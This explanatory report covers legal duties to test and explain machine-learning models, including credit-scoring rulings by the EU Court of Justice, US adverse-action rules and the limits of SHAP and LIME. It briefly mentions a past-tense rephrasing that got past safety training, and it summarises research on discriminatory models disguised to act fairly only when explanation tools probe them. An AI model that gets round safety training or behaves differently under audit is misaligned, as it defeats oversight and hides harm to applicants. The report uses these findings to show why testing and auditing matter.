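# Legal and ethical duties of developers to test and explain machine-learning models that affect people

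## What testing, explanation and opacity mean

Companies and public bodies use machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from data, to score loan applicants, raise alarms in hospitals, steer cars and answer questions from the public. When a model gets something wrong, people can lose money, opportunities or their health. Laws on data protection, consumer credit, product safety and accidents, among others, affect what developers must do beforehand and what they must pay for afterwards. Developers often cannot fully explain why a model produced a particular output, which creates difficulty under all of these laws.

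If a bank refuses a woman a loan because a model rated her a poor risk, she will mainly want an explanation of which facts counted against her, whether they were correct and what she could change. If a man ends up in hospital after following a chatbot's advice on how much of a medicine to take, he will mainly want to know about testing, including whether anybody checked how the chatbot answers questions about doses and whether the company knew of the problem. He will also want to know who will pay. The woman would benefit from knowing how the bank's model was tested too, and the man from an explanation of the chatbot's answer. They may never have dealt with the company that trained the model.

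### Learning from examples

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, contrasts this with machine learning, using two hypothetical programs for university admissions. The first multiplies an applicant's score on the SAT, an American entrance test, by 10 and their school grade average by 6, adjusts for the difficulty of the school, and admits the top tenth. A refused applicant could redo the calculation. The second program receives the same figures and the university's past decisions, and has to find its own way of sorting applicants, without instructions about which factors matter.

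How it finds a way is easiest to see in Bathaee's smallest example, a model that predicts how fast a person can run a mile:

predicted mile time = A × height + B × weight + C × age

The training procedure compares the predictions with the real times of hundreds or thousands of people and keeps adjusting A, B and C to reduce the error. The final numbers, called weights, are what the model has learned. With only three weights, a person can see how much age affects the prediction. Neural networks, which underlie most current systems, also learn by adjusting weights to reduce error, but they pass the data through many layers of connected units, and the large ones have billions or trillions of weights, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

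A machine-learning model has no written specification against which to check each output, only a training objective that may loosely fit the developer's purpose. Bengio and colleagues point out, for example, that a developer may train a language model to predict the next word when the goal is a product that gives accurate and helpful information.

The loan model is predictive, meaning it outputs a score, class or ranking about a person or event. The chatbot runs on a generative model, which produces text, images or actions in response to a request. Checking a predictive model is at least conceptually simple, because borrowers either repay or they don't, though a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A generative model is harder to check because the requests it receives don't come from a fixed list and often have no single right answer. It also usually reaches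 the public as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access, so a harmful answer may come from a model or another part of the system.

### Secrecy and complexity

People call a model a "black box" for two different reasons, which have different remedies. The first is secrecy. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, without its owner revealing how it works. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, cites the Wisconsin case of *Loomis*, in which the courts tolerated this because the program was proprietary and the decision had a separate rationale. A court or regulator can remedy secrecy by ordering the owner to open the files so that an expert can examine them.

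A complex model can remain opaque even after full disclosure. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which has complete access to its own models, yet he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can say with any precision why a generative model picks one word rather than another when it summarizes a text. If the bank gave the refused applicant every weight in a large neural network, she would be no better informed. Górski likewise holds that even full disclosure of source code and training data would give a consumer nothing she could act on.

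A model is opaque if people cannot trace its outputs to reasons they can follow and check, even with full access to it. Many models used to make decisions about people are secret but not opaque in this sense. Logistic regression, a common method in credit scoring, produces a formula that a trained person can read, and Górski reports that banks tend to prefer such simple models where they are accurate enough.

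Opacity also comes in degrees. Bathaee distinguishes "weak" black boxes, which outsiders can probe to roughly rank the inputs by importance, from "strong" ones, for which even a rough ranking is impossible, and concedes that real systems fall somewhere between. Opacity can change as research advances, so a claim that nobody can explain a model should be dated. Amodei describes how researchers traced the steps by which a language model got from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when asked for a state capital. They had also identified more than 30 million internal concepts in one medium-sized model, though he suspected that even a small model holds a billion or more.

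### What a test can establish

Evaluation means measuring a model's behaviour on chosen inputs, before or after release. It does not require anyone to understand the model, which is a large part of its appeal. One common measure for predictive models in medicine is the c statistic, which is how often the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who went on to have the outcome than to one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

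Testing a model on the same data used to build it can make it look better than it is. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) used the records of 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial to repeatedly build models predicting who would die in hospital within 28 days. They drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, and ten of the fourteen inputs were noise. A model built on all the data scored 0.815, where 1 is perfect. Models built and tested on the same small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1. A near-perfect score here mostly reflects how closely the model fits chance patterns in its sample, and performance usually drops on new patients.

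External validation is therefore important because it tests a model on data from a different place or time than the data used to build it. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, describe it as a test of whether a model works for other patients and benefits them. Passing this test has limits. Populations, hospitals and record-keeping differ, so Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary and conclude that a model "can never be proven to be always valid". They dislike the phrase "validated model" because it sounds like official approval. In practice, external validation is often the last check before doctors start using a model. According to *All models are local* (2023), studies of how the model then affects patients are rare.

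Generative models are harder to test because nobody can list all the possible inputs in advance. Developers run standard sets of questions and use red-teaming, in which people or programs pose as attackers and try to provoke bad behaviour. Both methods miss some failures. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense, a weakness that tests written only in the present tense would not have found.

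Post-market monitoring is the duty to watch how a product performs after sale and to correct it, since testing before release can miss problems. With models, this tends to need two parties, because the organisation using the model sees the results but usually only the company that built it can change it.

### Explaining and justifying

The bank could give the woman who was refused a loan a global explanation, which describes the data the model uses and how much each item counts across all applicants. Or it could give her a local explanation, which covers her own score. The two can differ. In an example from Górski, income carries half the weight in the model overall, but credit history decides a particular case. An accurate global explanation would then mislead that applicant about why she was refused.

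*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) uses "explanation" only for an account of a particular outcome, and says it should give the main factors or show whether changing one of them would have changed the result. Feature attribution identifies the main factors by dividing the output among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have produced a different result. People can't make some of these changes. A woman of fifty-five could cancel some credit cards, but she can't act on learning that the model would have approved her at fifty. That information is still useful because it gives her grounds to complain of discrimination.

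Third, the bank could offer a justification, meaning the facts, rules and argument that make the decision proper. Górski argues that this is what consumers need. He observes that people expect a judge to give legal reasons, not a record of firing neurons, and says a bank that relies on a score should do the same.

The comparison is partly persuasive, because a justification gives the applicant something to dispute and a table of weights does not. But a bank could write a respectable justification for a refusal that was actually based on her postcode, and she would never know. To find out, she needs a faithful explanation, meaning an accurate account of what produced the output. This is the hardest kind of explanation to supply for an opaque model.

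### Before the sale and after the harm

The maker of a dangerous product normally identifies its hazards, designs it to meet a standard, tests it, and warns buyers about the risks that remain. After the sale, the maker monitors the product in use and, if a serious fault comes to light, recalls it, which means taking back or repairing units already sold. Product safety law requires these steps, and a public authority can enforce them before anyone is hurt.

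The sequence is strictest for medicines. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that an American drug company must give the Food and Drug Administration extensive evidence from clinical trials before it may sell a drug. Everyone involved expects further risks to emerge once a larger and more varied population takes the drug, so the company must keep monitoring it and revise the label as soon as reasonable evidence links it to a serious hazard. These duties don't depend on a complete account of how the drug works in each patient, which makes drug regulation a tempting model for AI.

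Liability, by contrast, begins when someone who has been harmed sues. It influences makers in advance only because they want to avoid paying damages. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. It once protected few people, because an injured person could generally sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. In the early twentieth century, the American case *MacPherson v. Buick* removed that barrier, so a driver or even an injured pedestrian could sue a car maker directly.

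Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Under Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of American law that most states have since followed on this point, the seller of a dangerously defective product is liable even if it took "all possible care" (Section 402A is reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*). The injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, so sellers are not liable for every accident. The torts text on Open Casebook describes one in which a driver crashed into a bicycle shop in a car with no known defect.

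American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), a man blamed his crash on a faulty axle assembly in his nearly new truck. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury had not had to decide whether the part departed from Ford's specifications.
- A **design defect** is a fault in the design itself, present in every copy. Most American courts weigh the risks of the design against its benefits, and some require the injured person to point to a reasonable alternative.
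- A **warning defect** is a failure to give reasonable instructions or to warn of risks that are not obvious.

Only the first kind is fully strict. Sharkey notes that courts judge designs and warnings by tests that rely on reasonableness, which makes those tests similar to negligence.

Opacity makes these rules harder to apply. Negligence generally depends on what harm the defendant could have foreseen, and Bathaee argues that the makers of a black box cannot foresee what it will do. Bathaee also rejects strict liability, on the grounds that people cannot take precautions against something they cannot predict. But a developer who cannot predict a particular wrong answer about a dose may know from evaluation that a certain share of such answers will be wrong, and can act on that knowledge. There are also reasons for strict liability besides encouraging care. Sharkey lists the maker's ability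 to spread losses through insurance or prices, and the difficulty an injured person faces in proving what went wrong inside a factory. The second reason seems to apply more strongly to a neural network.

Product liability typically covers physical injury and damage to property. The man in hospital has a physical injury, but he may have to argue that a chatbot counts as a product. The refused applicant has neither kind of loss, so she must rely mostly on rules about credit, data and discrimination.

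### Who owes what, and in what sense

The developer is whoever builds or trains the model or system and supplies it. The deployer is the organisation that uses it on or for people. A bank that trains its own scoring model is both. More often the roles are separate, as when a shop runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, and each party may then lack information the other holds. The legal duty to explain can fall on the party that knows less about the model. Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which Górski quotes in full, the affected person requests an explanation from the deployer, which may have bought a model it cannot explain.

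A legal duty is one that a court or regulator can enforce, in a given place and from a given date. A moral duty holds whether or not any law backs it. A developer that knows its model misjudges older applicants may have a moral duty to them even where no statute requires it to tell them. A company can also satisfy a disclosure rule with a page of figures that leaves the applicant no better informed.

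Whether a developer can explain a model's output is a separate question from whether it has a duty to. If it cannot, one might conclude that it has no such duty, or equally that it should not sell the model for that purpose. The law sometimes takes the second view. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessment, where a legal requirement to explain decisions keeps opaque models from being used.

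Which of these conclusions is right, and for which uses? When developers cannot fully explain a model's outputs, what do they owe the people it affects, and who should bear the risk that remains after testing and explanation?

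## The duty to explain a refusal: a credit score in Austria

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK's attempt to find out how the company had reached that result took more than five years and went as far as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

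### CK's case

According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything beyond what it had already told her. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but in October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at its prediction of her behaviour.

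That ruling became final, but the company told CK nothing further. She asked the City Council of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to act. The council decided that the company had already done enough.

CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert said it had to disclose at least the data about CK that went into the score (her date of birth, address and sex, for example), the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same points. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information it gave her.

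The Vienna court wanted the company's account checked because it saw clear signs that the account was untrue. The score the company had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, yet the assessment used for the phone contract rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court asked the CJEU what the law entitled CK to know.

### Articles 15 and 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Article 15 lets people ask a controller what data it holds about them. They can also find out under Article 15(1)(h) whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for them.

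Article 22 defines the decisions in question and gives people a right not to be subject to them. They are decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions under any of the exceptions may use especially sensitive data, such as health data, only under narrow conditions.

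Article 15(1)(h) guarantees information about the logic "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, so a company that can show it made no such decision has a good argument for withholding that information.

### Who made the decision

A credit agency can easily argue that it doesn't make the decision, because it only produces a number and someone else turns the customer away. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy to withhold the factors and their weights. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

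In December 2023 the CJEU (2023) ruled against SCHUFA on this point. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. It affected OQ significantly because, as the German court found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

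The Court also worried that if the bank alone were considered to have made a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The bank would owe her one but generally would not have the information needed to give it.

Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer, explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the Article 22 duties therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender. These duties go beyond explanation, because the Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An agency in SCHUFA's position may not score people unless an exception covers it. SCHUFA's best chance of an exception was a German statute on scoring. Among other things, the statute requires the data to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognised statistical method, which is closer to a duty to test than a duty to explain.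 The German court seriously doubted that the statute complied with EU law, and the CJEU left that question for the German court to decide.

Whether the ruling applies to an agency depends on how much weight its clients give the score, which the agency may not know and cannot fully control. The ruling may also reach well beyond credit. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the data protection commissioner in Hamburg observed on the day of the judgment that AI systems also often prepare decisions for others.

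Dun & Bradstreet had the same role as SCHUFA, and the phone operator had the same role as the bank. These agencies owe an explanation because they process the applicant's data, not because they developed a model. A software firm that sold an agency its scoring model but never handled anyone's data would probably owe CK nothing under these articles. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, by contrast, people request an explanation from the deployer. Morally, the phone operator seems to owe CK something too, since it chose to turn her away because of a score it may not have been able to explain.

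### What the company must explain

The CJEU had paused CK's case while it decided the SCHUFA case, and then asked the Vienna court whether the question still needed an answer. The question still did, because the SCHUFA judgment had settled who must explain but not what they must say.

On 27 February 2025 the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. This had been open to doubt because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" for this right only in its preamble. The Court reasoned that the information is meant to help CK use her right to contest the decision, which she cannot do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

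She can therefore demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show her which of her data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says it must also show her how the company used them.

Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself. Most applicants lose little without the formula, but one who can read it, or pay someone to read it, would learn more from it than from a paragraph of plain language and could spot a mistake by the company.

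The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the operator accepts customers who score 500 or more, and CK scored 480. The company might tell her that she would have scored 505 if she had lived at her current address for two years instead of one. She could then check whether the company had the right date for her move, and object if she thought how long she had lived there was a poor reason to refuse her a phone.

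The word "actually" in the Court's phrase matters most for the contradiction that the Vienna court had noticed, because it entitles CK to an explanation of the calculation that led to the refusal. Equal weighting is simple to understand, but it apparently produced a good score, so it cannot explain the refusal. The Court held that if the company had calculated a second, less favourable profile for the phone operator, CK has a right to see that profile as part of her own data. The company must then also explain how it calculated that profile and why it differs from the one it showed her.

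The Court did not give CK everything the expert thought she needed to verify the answer. In particular, it did not endorse giving her the list of other people's scores. That list contains personal data about strangers, and the Court treated it the same way as trade secrets.

### Who weighs trade secrets

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian provision had, as a rule, denied access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

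In a summary of the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, Thomas Helbing, a Munich lawyer, interprets it as favouring data protection in principle without creating a general duty to disclose the algorithm. That seems right. The company can no longer decide for itself whether its claim to secrecy is valid, but it may still keep the secret from CK if the judge agrees.

The CJEU only interprets EU law in cases like this one, so the Vienna court had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell CK. In March 2026 the CJEU recognised that a company may refuse a request from somebody who asks for their data solely to claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*. This limit would not have applied to CK, who wanted to understand a refusal.

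### American lenders must give reasons

In the United States the duty falls on the lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to state the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It has to name what counted against her, such as too little income for the amount she requested, and can't just reply that she failed to reach the required score.

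A lender owes these reasons even if another company supplied the model, as FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* points out. The lender therefore carries the legal risk of a model it did not build, and has good cause to buy only from a developer that can supply the reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, twice addressed what this means for complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) concluded that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the actual reason for the refusal was different.

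The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, in a notice titled *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and it is cutting back its enforcement. It said that many of its past documents had gone further than the statutes allow, but did not say this of the two circulars in particular. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

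The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons for a refusal; the withdrawn circulars only interpreted that duty. Refused applicants can sue under the Act themselves. In practice, though, they have lost a clear official statement that complexity is no excuse, and a regulator that was inclined to act on it.

The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026 but did not change the notice of reasons. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, all in effect since 21 July. The bureau removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have challenged the rule in court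 with a *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

The end of the effects test still matters to applicants refused by a model. A model can disadvantage a group unintentionally, and the test gave lenders a reason to look for such patterns before an applicant complained. A letter listing the reasons for one applicant's refusal is a poor substitute, because it does not show her how the model treats other applicants.

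Unlike CK, a refused American borrower gets an answer quickly and without a lawsuit, but it is likely to lack detail. She may learn that her income was too low but not how much more she would have needed, which a counterfactual explanation would include.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European rules may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The amendments on data, which include a new version of Article 22, are not in force, although those on AI already are.

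The Commission's version would set out when companies may take automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also settle whether the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract can apply when an employee could have made the decision. People can now argue that it can't. Under the proposal, a company could automate the decision anyway if it met the other conditions. Supporters want this certainty, and a phone operator would understandably not want to pay staff to review every contract worth 10 euros a month.

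EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. Part of the difference is that under a prohibition the company must show that an exception applies, whereas under a general permission it can automate first and the applicant has to find the fault. The right to an explanation would not necessarily disappear, since Article 15(1)(h) already covers lawful automated decisions, but people would probably face more decisions that they had to ask about.

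The governments of the member states appear to have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate, seemed to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Lexie White's account of that position, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, and mentions no change to Article 22.

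The European Parliament is due to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. In *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament to the GDPR and cookie rules. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once Parliament has settled its position. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 and the CJEU's reading of it apply.

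### When the scorer does not know

CK's case was about secrecy. The expert asked for a formula and a table of values, which suggests that the company had a formula a person could read, and the company argued that it did not have to share it. The CJEU therefore did not have to decide what happens if a scorer uses an opaque model and cannot say why an applicant scored badly. But it held that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a controller of the duty to explain.

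Such a scorer could still offer a counterfactual explanation. It needs only to run the model again with altered data and note when the result changes:

- the model gives CK's data *x* a score *f(x)*, which is below the cut-off *t*
- the scorer looks for a small change to her data, giving *x′*, for which *f(x′)* is at least *t*

Nobody has to understand *f* to do this, and the result is a true statement about how the model behaves. But many such changes usually exist, and the scorer chooses which to report. It could tell CK about the length of her tenancy without mentioning that the model would also have accepted her if she were a man.

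It is also doubtful whether a counterfactual describes the "procedure and principles actually applied". It shows which changes would turn a refusal into an acceptance for applicants with data similar to CK's, but not why those changes affect the model's result. The Court said only that a national court "could" find this kind of explanation sufficient for profiling like CK's, and a judge might be harder to satisfy if the scorer could offer nothing else. Feature attribution is another option, but researchers dispute how accurate it is for opaque models.

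If none of this is good enough, the scorer cannot fulfil its duty to explain. The Court did not say what happens then, but the most natural reading is that the scorer should not use that model for such decisions. It could switch to a model that people can read, or its clients could have an employee make a real decision in which the score plays only a minor part. The CFPB's 2022 circular gave American lenders similar guidance. This burden seems reasonable for credit, where many banks already use readable models.

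Detecting a false explanation is a harder problem. A judge with the formula and CK's data could redo the calculation and see whether it produced the refusal. With a large neural network, the judge could run the model to confirm the score but still not know whether the company's explanation of it was true.

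## Whether explanations of opaque models are true

A lender can use popular programs such as LIME and SHAP to get a list of reasons out of almost any model, however opaque. These two programs don't need access to the inside of the model. They feed it many altered versions of an applicant's data, record how the score changes, and calculate how much each item contributed. The lender can then put the top few items in a refusal letter. It is hard to say whether the reasons in the letter are true, even for a model with only two inputs.

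### Three correct answers about one refusal

Suppose a lender's model uses only two factors to estimate an applicant's risk of default, a high credit card balance and a short credit history. The estimate is 4% for people with neither factor, 6% for people with only one, and 20% for people with both. The lender refuses anyone above 10%. An applicant with both factors is refused and asks how much each one counted.

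SHAP would answer with Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players who produced it. The calculation starts from a person with neither factor, adds the factors one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

- balance first: the balance adds 2 points (4% to 6%), then the history adds 14 (6% to 20%)
- history first: the history adds 2 points, then the balance adds 14

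Each factor gets (2 + 14) / 2 = 8 points. Together they account for the 16 points between 4% and her 20%.

Paying off her balance would lower the applicant's predicted risk from 20% to 6%, and the lender would accept her. A longer credit history would do the same. Either change removes 14 points because the model adds much more risk for the two factors together than for either alone. But the explanation attributes only 8 points to her balance, so she could easily conclude that paying it off would leave her at 12%, which is still too high.

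The lender could instead compare her with people who have short histories but low balances, which makes the starting risk 6%. The explanation then attributes all 14 points to her balance and none to her history. She might conclude that her short history didn't matter, although a longer one would have got her the loan.

| Question | High balance | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| How do the factors share the gap between her and someone with neither? | 8 points | 8 points |
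| How far would her risk fall without this factor alone? | 14 points | 14 points |
| How do they share the gap between her and people with short histories and low balances? | 14 points | 0 points |

Every number in the table is correct for the question beside it, but a letter that includes the number without the question can still mislead her. An American lender must state its principal reasons, but it could choose the last comparison, leave her short history out of the letter, and defend the omission with a respectable calculation.

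This model isn't opaque, but the ambiguity still arises because its two factors interact, and a more complicated model can have more interactions. Here the lender can clear up any confusion by giving her the four risk figures, which she can use to answer any of the questions. With twenty yes-or-no factors, there would be more than a million combinations, so she would have to rely on somebody's summary.

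### Choosing between methods

Data scientists often find that different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had seen such conflicts. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed that a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another showed that it counted against it.

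The researchers then measured the problem with six methods and four datasets, including records of 1,000 German loan applicants and 4,937 American defendants. They trained a neural network on the defendants' data, which has seven factors, and compared the methods in pairs. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the two methods ranked the factors in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The conflicts were generally worse for the loan data, which has twenty factors. But when the task was to recognise objects in images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the parts of a picture in nearly the same order.

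Conflicting results don't prove that a method is wrong, since the results may be answers to different questions, as with the 8 and the 14 above. The practical problem is how people choose between methods.

 

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues found 14 people who had met such conflicts in their own work. In this small group, seven relied on a personal rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. An applicant who receives a letter explaining a decision has no way of knowing that anyone chose between conflicting explanations.

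*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods conflict less. This would make refusal letters more consistent but not necessarily true, because two methods can agree on an answer that misleads the applicant.

### Explanations from an interested party

A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused a customer has a reason to prefer one that the customer can't dispute. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this conflict of interest makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for their legal purpose.

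The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and the group with which it compares the customer. In a simple example with two groups of people, the researchers moved almost all the credit for a decision from one factor to another by changing only the comparison group, as in the last row of the table above. The bank can also choose among many counterfactual explanations. For each applicant in the German loan data, the researchers found more than 100 changes that would each have reversed the result under a common type of opaque model.

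A dishonest company can also hide a model's discrimination from LIME and SHAP. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that made decisions purely by race or sex, then disguised them. The altered records that LIME and SHAP generate often look unlike real people's, so the disguised model can detect them and discriminate only when it receives a real person's record.

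In tests on the defendants' data, LIME ranked an irrelevant factor first, in place of race, for every defendant. The disguise worked less well against SHAP, displacing race from first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% in a version with two irrelevant factors, and the disguised model did not always reproduce the original's decisions. The models were deliberately extreme, and the study does not show that any lender disguises its models this way. But the results show that when the company under examination controls both the model and the explanation, an explanation that reveals no bias is weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

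Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. This seems right for detecting discrimination, because a pattern across thousands of applicants is better evidence than any number of explanation letters. Direct testing is less help to an applicant who wants to know why she was refused and can't run the model.

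They also say that a complicated opaque model has no unique true reason for a decision. The credit example supports this, but it also suggests a partial remedy. Once somebody specifies the question and the comparison group, there is only one right answer. A regulator could specify both, which would take away much of the lender's freedom to choose its explanation.

### What the mathematics rules out

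A second credit model gives a risk of 4% for applicants with neither factor, 12% for those with one and 20% for those with both. The Shapley values for an applicant with both are again 8 points each. But under this model, paying off her balance lowers her risk only to 12%, and the lender still refuses her. If she knows only the Shapley values, she can't tell which model the lender uses, so she can't tell whether paying off the balance would help.

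Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for the comparison group, as 8 + 8 = 20 − 4 does.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each factor, each factor gets the contribution it would get by itself.

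SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another common method. Suppose someone uses only the contributions to judge whether raising a factor would raise or lower the score. Call the guaranteed chance of being right when the true answer is "raise" the sensitivity, and the guaranteed chance of being right when it is "lower" the specificity. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

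A coin toss already achieves ½ + ½ = 1.

The proof assumes that the factor can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and that the comparison group includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the applicant and to follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. Linear models aren't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

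The theorem is about guarantees across a whole family of models, so explanation methods might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the person in question, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data like a lender's. No method did well on images, and nobody could know in advance which method would work.

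Another difficulty is that correlated factors can substitute for each other. If income and rent rise together, one model may rely mainly on income and an equally accurate one mainly on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such correlations no complete ranking of the factors can be both faithful and stable. A lender that retrains its model could therefore give an applicant different reasons even though neither the applicant nor the model's accuracy has changed.

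These results largely do not affect counterfactual explanations, because the lender finds them by rerunning the model on altered data. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying. In one of their examples, with ten factors and a limit on how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect at least 90% of cases where the model reacts to a small change, with no false alarms. A computer can easily handle that many runs, and a deployer can do them without the developer's help if its contract allows it.

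The CJEU's suggestion in CK's case was therefore technically sensible. A counterfactual may give an applicant less information than she wants, but she can rely on it if the lender reports it honestly.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should stop trying to explain opaque models where the stakes are high and instead build models that people can read, such as short decision trees and models that add up a separate effect for each factor. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and doubts that such decisions ever require an opaque model. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable one.

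The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues repeat this view, but the models they trained for their own experiments give it little support:

| Model | Accuracy, defendants | Accuracy, loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (readable) | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

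The readable model tied for first place on one dataset and came within one percentage point of first on the other. This is thin evidence, because the loan test used only 200 applicants, so one percentage point is two people, and the models for defendants predicted a commercial risk score rather than whether they reoffended. Bordt and colleagues likewise found that a linear model and a random forest performed about equally well on small medical datasets. A bank with millions of records might gain more from an opaque model, and even a small gain could spare many people a wrongful refusal.

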